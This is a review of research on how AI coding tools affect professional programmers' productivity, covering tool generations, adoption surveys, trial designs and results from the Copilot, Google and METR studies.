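# The costs and benefits of AI coding tools for professional programmers: what productivity studies find

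## The tools, the work and the kinds of study

AI coding tools use a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code, to write or change code. They reached the general market in June 2022, and most professional developers now use one at work. Employers pay for them, by subscription, by amount of use, or both, because they expect developers to get more done.

An AI coding tool is worthwhile if the value of the extra useful output exceeds the tool's price plus the cost of extra checking and repair. Only the price appears on a bill. Extra output is hard to value because most of what a developer produces has no price of its own, and checking and repair often fall on someone other than the person who used the tool, sometimes months later. Researchers have mostly measured parts of this calculation, and which part depends on the stage of the work at which they measured.

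### From a request to a release

Suppose customers of an online shop ask for a way to download their invoices. Someone at the shop records the request as an issue in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks and faults. Once the team agrees on what to build, a developer opens a branch, a separate line of work on the code that doesn't affect anyone else's, and starts writing. When she finishes a coherent piece, such as the invoice layout, she saves it as a commit, a reversible change with a short description. The whole job may take one commit or twenty.

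When the download button works, she submits a pull request, a proposed change that she asks others to read and, if they accept it, merge into the main code. In the code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions and may send it back for corrections. The new code joins the main code only after he approves it. Customers don't see the change until the team publishes a release, a numbered version of the project that also includes whatever else the team has merged in the meantime.

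*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, treats these stages as a sequence. Lines of code make up files, files make up commits, commits make up pull requests, pull requests make up projects, and projects lead to releases. Researchers can count output at any stage, and the counts need not rise or fall together. A developer who doubles her commits may have built twice as much, split the same work into smaller pieces, or added changes that are still waiting for a colleague's review.

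### Three generations of tool

Code editors have long offered to complete a word. Microsoft's IntelliSense did so from 1996 by looking up the names that could legally come next, but it could not write new logic. Language models made that possible. In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code, which solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems at the first attempt. GitHub built Copilot on Codex and released a preview in June 2021 and the general version a year later, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review named after the practice of building software without reading the generated code.

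The first version of Copilot was an autocomplete tool, the earliest of the three generations. It uses the code and comments around the cursor to suggest the next lines, which the developer accepts, edits or ignores. The developer still decides what each part of the program should do. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many developers also pasted questions and code into chatbots, and in September 2023 chat windows became available inside code editors.

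Interactive agents came next, in early 2025 according to Demirer and colleagues, although the editor Cursor had been moving in that direction since 2023. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to other programs. Given a task, the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The surrounding software carries out the action, first asking the developer's permission if it is sensitive, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until its output marks the task as complete. A developer using an interactive agent, such as Claude Code run on her own machine, follows its work, corrects its course, approves the edits and remains responsible for fitting them into the project.

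An autonomous agent runs the same loop without anyone watching. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as she would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request, which she then reviews. Products such as Codex and Claude Code can be used as either sort of agent, so the boundary between the two is not sharp. The two uses differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

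Experiments with the 2022 version of Copilot measured how much it helped programmers type code, while experiments with autonomous agents measure the effect of having the agent write all the code and a person check it. Most published estimates are still for autocomplete and chatbots.

### How far use has spread

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its yearly survey since 2023. The share of respondents who used them rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to *A look back before we look forward* (Stack Overflow, 2026). Agent use was 31% in 2025 and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. In the full 2026 survey, 66% of AI users used coding agents, and 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so every day, according to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026).

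*AI Coding Agents* (2026), from the code editor company JetBrains, reports higher figures. Among more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. The gap is probably due in part to who answered. JetBrains counted only people who program for a living and asked about their work, whereas Stack Overflow's survey is open to anyone interested in technology. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, though it reweights its sample so that its own customers do not dominate.

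Developers who use an agent every week vary in how much of their code they leave to it. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same developers attributed an average of 47% of the previous month's code to agents alone. About a fifth wrote no code without AI help, but 23% belonged to a group that still wrote most of its code by hand.

Researchers can also estimate how many projects use agents without surveying anyone, because agents often leave traces in a project, such as an instruction file or a line in a commit that names the agent as co-author. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted agents by 21 February 2026, and 32% to 38% by the end of May. The same team had estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely)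 Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

A follow-up by the same team, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found that the share was far higher among projects created after late August 2025, at 72% to 76% in April 2026. Many of those projects are themselves about AI agents, so they don't represent new software in general. But the counts also miss some use, because developers can switch the traces off and autocomplete leaves none.

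By late 2026, most employers are deciding how much AI to use, which generation of tools, and for what work, rather than whether to use it at all. The spread of these tools makes them harder to study, because a comparison needs programmers who work without them, and such programmers are becoming scarce and less typical of the profession.

### What each kind of study can and cannot show

Simply comparing developers who use a tool with those who do not is misleading. Developers who choose the tool may be keener, younger or working on easier projects, so a difference in output could be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. A randomised trial removes this problem within the study by assigning the tool to developers or tasks at random.

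In a randomised trial on set tasks, everyone does the same exercise, so their times are easy to compare. The best-known example had 95 programmers write a small web server, some with Copilot and some without. Such trials are fairly cheap to run, but the exercise is usually short, self-contained and new to the participants, while much professional work consists of changing a large body of old code that the developer already knows.

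Even a well-run trial yields only an estimate, because another group of developers would have given a somewhat different average. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. In an invented trial, 100 developers do the same task, half of them with the tool, and the average time is 100 minutes without it and 80 with it. If individual times vary with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from about 4 to 36 minutes. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true saving. With ten developers in each group instead of fifty, the same averages would give an interval from a loss of 18 minutes to a saving of 58, and researchers could not rule out that the tool slows people down. The interval accounts only for chance differences between groups of developers, so it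 does not widen if the task is unlike real work.

A trial on developers' own tasks deals with that last objection. Each developer lists jobs that her project needs anyway, and researchers randomly decide for each job whether she may use AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run the most discussed trials of this kind. Comparing each developer with herself helps, but occupying professionals for weeks is expensive, so these trials tend to be small. Developers also know which jobs allow AI. Those who don't want to do certain jobs by hand may leave them off the list or stay out of the trial, which brings back the selection effect.

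In a field experiment, an employer gives a random part of its staff access to the tool and compares their records with everyone else's some months later. Participants do their real work, and there can be thousands of them. But not everyone given access uses the tool. Suppose the staff with access complete 6% more pull requests than the rest, but only 60% of them ever use the tool. If access made no difference to the other 40%, the gain among users was 6% divided by 0.6, or 10%. This division also widens the confidence interval. Some people in the comparison group will have started using a tool of their own, which reduces the measured difference. The outcomes come from the company's systems, usually as counts of commits or pull requests and rarely as measures of their value.

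An event study compares developers before and after they adopt a tool with similar non-adopters over the same period, without random assignment. This design allows very large samples and can cover recent tools, but developers often try something new just as a busy period begins, when their commits would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who was about as active on the corresponding date and over the twelve weeks before it. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately. They also checked that the two groups had followed the same trend before adoption, and they applied the method to new coding tools without AI to see whether it produced gains where none should exist. These checks make a false result less likely, but matching on past activity cannot detect a developer who adopts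 an agent because she is about to start a big project.

Surveys are quick and can cover matters that leave no record, such as whether people like the work. One weakness is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, but only 14,428 people answered its question on attitudes to AI, of whom 62% were favourable. The confidence interval on that figure is less than a percentage point either way, but the error from leaving out the people who didn't answer the question could be many times larger, and its direction is unknown.

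Surveys are also limited by how accurately people can report their own work. The JetBrains respondents estimated how much of their code was written by agents, with AI assistance and by hand. The average shares were 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%. JetBrains attributes this to the broad answer brackets and imperfect recall, and it had already removed the least plausible answers. If developers cannot estimate these shares to within about ten percentage points, their estimates of hours saved deserve at least as much caution.

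### Why productivity has no single measure

The studies differ as much in what they measure as in how they make comparisons. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review, covers 45 studies of developers working with AI coding tools. Twenty-seven set out to examine productivity, and the other 18 examined related matters such as satisfaction. Together the studies used 187 different measures, and the typical study used five.

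Studies measure time more often than anything else, but they seldom measure it the same way. Some researchers record how long a task takes, some ask developers to rate their speed on a scale, and others interview developers and categorize the answers. Some measure the time until a colleague approves a pull request, and others the time until the merge, which may come later. Wittig and colleagues concluded that most such results can be compared by direction (faster or slower) but not by size, so they did not try to calculate an average effect.

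They counted 167 results in the productivity studies, of which 63% were positive, 10% negative and most of the rest neutral. Among results based on developers' own perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those that researchers measured directly. The questionnaires may explain part of this gap. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it changed nothing or that it made things worse, and the answer doesn't show which.

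The count is limited because one study could contribute several results and a small study has the same weight as a large one. It also provides little evidence about lasting effects, since 34 of the 45 studies observed people only once and six followed them over a long period. Twelve of the 27 productivity studies discussed no outside factor, such as the developer's experience or the difficulty of the task, that might explain their results.

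Some headline numbers that seem to conflict may therefore be compatible. Michels and colleagues looked at the sharpest contrast, between a 26% gain in field experiments and a 19% slowdown in a trial on developers' own projects, and argued that such findings fit together once one allows for differences in method, scope and length of observation. They conjecture that the tools save time on new code but save less, or even slow developers down, in large, long-established projects. This is plausible, but they found no study designed to test it.

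## Time saved on set tasks

The early case for AI coding tools rested largely on measurements of how long programmers took, with and without the tool, to finish an exercise. If a task takes T₀ minutes without AI and T₁ minutes with it, the time saved per task is (T₀ − T₁) / T₀, expressed as a percentage. A negative result means the tool slowed the programmer down.

### What the clock covers

Suppose the developer at the online shop needs 120 minutes to write the invoice layout by hand. With an interactive agent, she spends 10 minutes describing what she wants, 15 waiting while the agent works, 20 reading the code and 15 debugging it. All four activities count because she cannot finish the task without them, so the task takes 60 minutes, a saving of 50%.

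Waiting time is the hardest to count. If she answers a colleague's question while the agent works, the layout takes only 45 minutes of her attention and the saving is 62.5%. If she sits and watches, the saving is 50%. Some researchers record elapsed time and others only active time. Developers who run several agents at once are even harder to time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR considers its measurements for such developers unreliable in its trials on developers' own projects.

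The measured time also depends on when timing starts and stops. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a laboratory study of ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot, timed participants from when they had read the instructions and said they were ready until their code passed all the required tests. Trials on set tasks usually do something similar, so they leave out the work of deciding what to build, which the researchers have already done.

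Most set-task trials also leave out the work done after the tests pass. Suppose a colleague needs 30 minutes to review the handwritten invoice layout and 45 minutes to review the agent's version. The two people then spend a total of 150 minutes without AI and 105 with it, so the saving falls from 50% to 30%. If the agent's version also contains a fault that takes an hour to repair next month, the total rises to 165 minutes, which is longer than without AI. "Echoes of AI" did follow the code further, by having other developers change the finished programs later.

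### The Copilot trial of 2022

The best-known figure in the field comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Between 15 May and 20 June 2022 they hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Participants had six years of coding experience on average, and most came from India and Pakistan.

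Participants wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, a program that reads the text of a browser's request and returns the right file or error code. The group without Copilot could still search the internet. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Completion time was measured from the creation of a participant's copy of the starting code to the first commit that passed all twelve tests, which participants could read in advance.

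Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

In Peng and colleagues' study, the Copilot group took 55.8% less time on average than the group without it, 71 minutes instead of 161. The paper described this as "55.8% faster", and others have since repeated the figure as "55% faster". Measured as work per unit of time, the Copilot group's speed was 126% higher. A 55.8% increase in speed would have reduced the average time to about 103 minutes, a saving of only 36%.

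A tool that saves a share s of the time multiplies speed by 1 / (1 − s), and a tool that multiplies speed by k saves a share 1 − 1/k of the time. The percentage of time saved is close to the percentage gain in speed when the effect is small, since 10% less time means working 11% faster. The two differ more as the effect grows, so 50% less time means twice the speed and 90% less means ten times. The interval in the Copilot trial therefore runs from 1.27 times the speed to about nine times.

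When Peng and colleagues discussed the wider economy, they treated a 55.8% reduction in completion time as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which is less than half the increase in speed they measured. Participants estimated an average gain of 35%, and the researchers concluded that they had underestimated it. The size of the underestimate depends on whether participants were thinking of time or speed.

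Other early results are ambiguous in the same way. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, includes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the Copilot group completed tasks 42.36% faster. This could mean that the group took 42.36% less time, which is 1.73 times the speed, or that it worked at 1.42 times the speed, which takes 30% less time.

The Copilot trial is good evidence that the 2022 tool saved time on this exercise, but weak evidence of how much. The average covers only people who finished, so it excludes ten people with Copilot and fifteen without it. Five members of the Copilot group had not completed the sign-up and began without the tool, which probably made the measured effect smaller. A simple web server is also a familiar exercise, and the researchers did not examine the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests. Several of the researchers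 worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. Michels and colleagues found that most of the literature on AI and coding productivity cites the 55% figure, and that effects tended to shrink as researchers measured more broadly.

### Google's trial of 2024

Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google started from the web server exercise and designed a task closer to company work. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), they recruited 96 of the company's software engineers in June and July 2024 and randomly assigned half to use three AI features in Google's own code editor and half to switch them off. One feature suggested the next lines, another adjusted pasted code to fit its new place, and the third turned a written request into an edit.

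Participants received ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that recorded messages from an invented product, then update the related files until all the tests passed. The study measured time spent in the editor and in related tools such as code search.

The 93 people who finished took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it, or 16% less time. The researchers' best estimate of the saving is higher, at about 21% (1 − e^(−0.24), from an estimate of −0.24 on a log scale). They analysed the logarithm of each person's time, which keeps a few very slow participants from having too much influence on the result, and adjusted for differences between the groups. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.51 to 0.03 on the log scale, ranges from a 40% saving to a 3% loss.

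The adjustment mattered because chance had put more heavy coders in the AI group. About 44% of that group coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and people who coded that much finished about 32% sooner with or without AI. The difference between the groups was statistically significant by the usual 5% standard before the adjustment (p = 0.038) but not after it (p = 0.086). The second figure means that if the tools had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about 9 trials out of 100. Individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, and with that much variation 96 people are too few for a precise answer.

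Paradis and colleagues thought their estimate was lower than the Copilot trial's mainly because they had studied Google engineers rather than freelancers, whose skills probably varied more. The tasks also differed. But the two confidence intervals overlap between 21% and 40%, so the trials conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The Google paper also describes the two results as speed increases of 21% and 56%, but these figures are reductions in time, equivalent to speed increases of about 27% and 126%.

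### Copilot against an agent

In both trials, developers still put the program together themselves. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, tested what changes when an agent does more of the work. In April and May 2025 they recruited 20 students who used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. Three-quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot, which completed code and answered questions, and for 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order.

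The tasks were harder than in the earlier trials. Some participants fixed faults in large, established projects or added features to them, while others collected and analysed data from the internet. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

Participants solved 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 27.9 minutes with the agent, including the time when the agent was working. When timing the agent, the researchers counted only the 12.5 minutes when it had stopped and the participant was reading its output or writing the next instruction.

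The agent halved the developer's effort, but the task took slightly longer from start to finish. Much of the saved effort was routine work. One Copilot user needed about eight minutes to install the right software versions, which the agent did by itself. An employer gains from the other 15 minutes only if the developer can do something useful in them, and one participant reported "just kind of sitting there".

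The gap in correct solutions is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. The times are much less certain because the averages include only the solutions of 12 (60%) and 5 (25%) of the 20 participants. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

### Tasks that strain the definition

Time saved per task is most useful as a measure when a developer could finish the task with or without the AI tool and the task is long enough for the difference to matter.

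Some tasks are too short for an agent to save time. If changing the text on a button takes a developer two minutes by hand and three with an agent, the time saved is −50%. If she then uses the agent to cut a four-hour job to two hours, the time saved is +50%. The two percentages average zero, although her total time has fallen by 49%, from 242 minutes to 123. A study that covers many tasks should therefore state whether it averages percentages or adds up minutes.

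A task can also be too easy for the tool. A current agent could probably write the 2022 web server from the task description alone, so the programmer would do little more than paste in the description and wait. The time saving would be close to 100%, but an employer would learn almost nothing from it about work on a large, old program.

Developers spend much of their time on an unfamiliar task learning. Suppose a newcomer to a project needs 180 minutes to make a change by hand, including 120 to work out how the code fits together. If an agent lets her finish in 45 minutes, she saves 75%. A colleague who already knows the code would need 60 minutes by hand, so finishing in 45 with the same agent saves only 25%. Both percentages are correct, but the newcomer's time without AI includes learning the code and her colleague's doesn't.

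The newcomer who worked by hand also knows the code afterwards and can make the next change in about an hour. The one who relied on the agent may have to start almost from the beginning if the agent fails. In Chen and colleagues' trial, 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. Set-task trials measure the time saved by not learning the code, but they usually end before anyone needs that knowledge.

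The definition fails when only people using the tool being tested finish a task, because there is no time without the tool to compare against. In the same trial, nobody using Copilot solved either of the two data-analysis tasks in the time allowed, but some participants using the agent did. Leaving out such tasks, as a comparison of finishers does, removes the cases where the tool may help most.

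Comparing only the people who finish a task can hide much of the time AI saves. In an invented example, four people without AI and four with it each have two hours for a task. Without AI, two finish, in 60 and 90 minutes, and two run out of time. With AI, all four finish, in 40, 60, 80 and 110 minutes. The finishers average 75 minutes without AI and 72.5 with it, a saving of only 3%. If the two who ran out of time count as taking 120 minutes each, the average without AI is 97.5 minutes and the saving is 26%. The actual saving would be larger, since those two would have needed more than two hours. Researchers can avoid some of this distortion by comparing medians, as long as more than half of each group finishes, or by reporting the completion rate next to the time, as Chen and colleagues did.

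Outside a trial, a developer who uses AI for a task she could not do without it would usually have done something else instead. She has saved no time, but she has produced something new, whose value has to be assessed separately. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes between the gain on the tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. These gains can differ widely once people start choosing different tasks.

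### A newer model against an older one

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, avoids the problem of unfinished tasks by giving every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program was a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5.

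This task has no single finishing point, because a script can always run a little faster. The researchers therefore measured how long people using Fable 5 took to match the result that people using Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. It took them about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast, saving 45% of the time.

Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the figure measures the gain from a better model. The speedup over working without AI also depends on the effect of Opus 4.6, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their normal speed, Fable 5 would make them 1.4 times as fast.

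The comparison is still the useful one for an employer choosing between models, provided the work resembles the task. Speeding up a script probably suits agents better than most programming does, because the agent can time each attempt and see immediately whether it helped. A better model may save a developer less time when she has to read a change to judge whether it is right.

### Why the group without AI is disappearing

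Very few trials published in 2026 compare professional programmers using an agent on a set task with professionals working without AI. In January, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* reported that studies of coding agents were few and their results mixed. Later studies came close but lacked some part of this comparison.

Two of the studies had a group without AI. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compared 62 people using AI assistants with 14 people working without them, and those with AI completed more of every part of the task within a 25-minute limit. This result shows how much people completed, not how much time they saved, and the comparison group was small. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) randomly assigned five people to each condition, but the AI group had ChatGPT and no agent.

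More often, all participants have an agent and the researchers vary something else. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), 16 people used the same coding agent, and half also had a graph panel for tracking its work. Such a trial can show whether the panel helps, but not how long the tasks would take by hand.

The largest recent trial of an agent on skilled work studied social scientists rather than professional programmers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave Claude Code to 400 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, the number of empirical projects they had begun was 14% higher than in the comparison group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Some of the comparison group also used AI, with 25% using it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with access. The trial did not time tasks, so it gives no figure for time saved.

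Programmers are probably even harder to recruit for a group that must work without AI. Becker and colleagues found that a growing number of developers refused to take part in METR's second trial because they did not want to do any of their work without AI.

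## Experienced developers on their own projects: the METR trials

METR has run two randomised trials in which experienced developers worked on tasks from their own projects. In the first, in early 2025, developers took longer when they could use AI. METR started the second in August 2025 with newer tools and found signs that AI saved time, but it does not trust the estimate because so many developers by then objected to working without AI.

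### The trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on well-known open-source projects, such as the machine-learning library scikit-learn. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Most of the developers had programmed for over a decade, and on average they had spent five years on their project and made about 1,500 commits to it.

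Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split anything longer than two hours where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned 136 tasks to allow AI and 110 to prohibit it. Because the tasks were listed beforehand, developers who split the same work into more pull requests when using AI could not inflate the result, as they can in studies that count output.

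On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. METR gave them the paid version of Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, a chat window and an interactive agent, and it held a half-hour call to train them on it. The developers mostly used Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no AI, including AI autocomplete. METR paid them $150 an hour.

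### What the clock covered and how METR made the estimate

Developers reported their active working time in two parts. The first ran from reading the task to opening the pull request, including writing tests and checking the work. The second covered changes they made after a colleague's review. Neither part included time spent waiting for a reviewer or the reviewer's own time.

Unlike in most set-task trials, developers' work had to pass a colleague's review, in projects with strict rules about style, tests and documentation. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Twenty-seven tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so METR used the average time for these changes on tasks under the same condition. Under extreme assumptions about those 27, the final result stayed between 14% and 23%.

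Self-reported times can be wrong, so METR compared them with the length of the developers' screen recordings. On the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the self-reported times and 25% based on the recordings.

METR then fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the time the developer had forecast for the task without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. Because the equation uses logarithms, it treats the effect of AI as the same percentage change in time for short and long tasks. The forecast is a proxy for a task's difficulty, and accounting for difficulty makes the effect of AI easier to detect.

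The estimate of β is about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is a time saving of −19% per task. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119, so developers worked at 84% of their normal speed.

Comparing the two averages directly gives a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the AI group had slightly harder tasks, with an average forecast of 116 minutes versus 106, and the equation corrects for this.

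### What developers believed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result, and they were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks actually took (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). They also had some idea which tasks suited AI, since there was no slowdown on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more. But they greatly overestimated how much time AI would save overall.

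After the study, the developers gave a single estimate for all their work as a multiple of speed, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 half as fast. This avoided the confusion between time and speed in the 2022 Copilot trial. But no developer had seen how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. When Joel Becker of METR discussed the trial at the AI Engineer Code 2025 conference, one participant argued that people are especially bad at recalling how long something took. Becker thinks the gap between estimated and measured speed matters because some researchers propose to measure how much AI speeds up research by asking the people who do it.

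Developers may also mistake less effort for less time. Some in the trial said working with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubted that they did so only because they misjudged their speed.

### Where the time went

METR had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings and those that did not match the reported times, METR had 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

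With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and further time writing prompts. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat. The people labelling the screen recordings started with the shorter ones, so these figures may not hold for long tasks.

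One participant, who posts as Ruby, works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* (2025), he wrote that he used to look at social media while a prompt ran and kept looking long after the answer was ready. He added that he had been more disciplined during the trial.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five of them and against six, and could not tell for the other ten.

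One of the five factors is over-optimism about AI. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so if they had judged it correctly, they would have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down, and the average slowdown should have been close to zero. A 19% slowdown is hard to explain unless many of them kept using AI where it did not help.

The slowdown was also larger on tasks that developers knew well and could do from memory. METR measured this for the later half of the tasks by having developers rate their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. One developer using Git hooks (small programs that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of his project, saw no way for the agent to do better than he could.

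The size and age of the projects probably mattered too, but the evidence for this is thinner. Developers complained that the tools made stray edits in large files and introduced as many errors as they fixed in a big reorganisation of the code. METR's other evidence was a comparison with earlier trials, which had used small, new programs and found that the tools saved time, but those trials also differed in their participants and tools.

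Cursor's suggestions were often unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the code away and wrote it himself. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes to it.

The last of the five is tacit knowledge, what a developer knows about a project that nobody has written down. One developer gave the example of a line of code that has to stay because old data depends on it. This dependency isn't apparent from the code, and the developer may not think to mention it to the model.

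METR warned against relying on any of these explanations, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. It had stronger evidence against some others. Developers who used much the same editor with and without AI were 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. Those who finished every task METR had assigned them were 21% slower, so unfinished tasks probably didn't explain it either. Labellers found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed, which makes rule-breaking an unlikely cause too.

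The trial does not establish whether the extra time produced anything useful. On tasks with AI, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the added code was useful tests or documentation, some of the 19% slowdown came from doing more work. But developers who said AI had led them to widen their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it had not, which weakens this explanation.

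### Objections to the 19% figure

The trial had only sixteen developers. METR's main interval treats their 246 tasks as independent, but tasks done by the same person tend to resemble each other. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals with methods that allow for this, and a somewhat wider one when they also allowed for chance in which developers took part. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence of an average slowdown in this group, but little evidence about any individual. Three-quarters of the developers appeared to be slower with AI, but Ruby reported that his own interval ran from a slowdown of 200% to a speedup of 40%. METR did not claim that the group was typical of the profession.

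Most of the debate about the trial has been over how much practice the developers had with Cursor. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used it before the trial, and suggested that the trial had mostly measured people learning it. The results offer slight support for this, since the one developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI.

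Nate Rush, a METR researcher, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found time savings among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's participants had. More than 90% of the METR participants had used language models before, and most already worked in VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is based. The results also did not improve when METR left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did. The tentative evidence from the experienced user weakened after publication, when a second participant told METR that he too had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including his tasks reduces the gain among experienced users to roughly zero.

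These replies make a short learning period an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out skills that take hundreds of hours to acquire, and Rush agreed that the trial could not address those. He added that such skills would be hard to test for, because developers who have used AI for that long may have become worse at working without it. Their measured gain would then rise even if they were no faster with AI than before.

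Critics also objected that paying developers by the hour rewards slow work. But the developers earned the same rate with and without AI, so this incentive would distort the comparison only if they dawdled more in one condition than the other. METR considered paying a bonus for each finished task but decided against it because it would have encouraged developers to split tasks or lower their standards.

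A harder objection to answer is that developers may have held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. Ruby did this with important or daunting tasks, which he did not want to risk having to do by hand, and with large, open-ended ones, which were awkward to define. Becker told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that participants in the first trial had submitted basically all of their tasks. Ruby's account suggests that not everyone did, so the true effect in early 2025 may have been somewhat better than −19%.

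The models have changed since the trial. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when agents could often write the core of a change for these projects but left out tests or documentation. By July, Ruby found it plausible that AI had slowed him down in the spring but much harder to believe that it still did. The 19% slowdown was measured among experienced developers using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from it about later models.

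### The rerun of August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed. By then developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The method was the same, but METR cut the developers' pay to $50 an hour. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

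METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026, separately for returning and new developers. A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Rerun, 10 returning developers | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Rerun, 47 new developers | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

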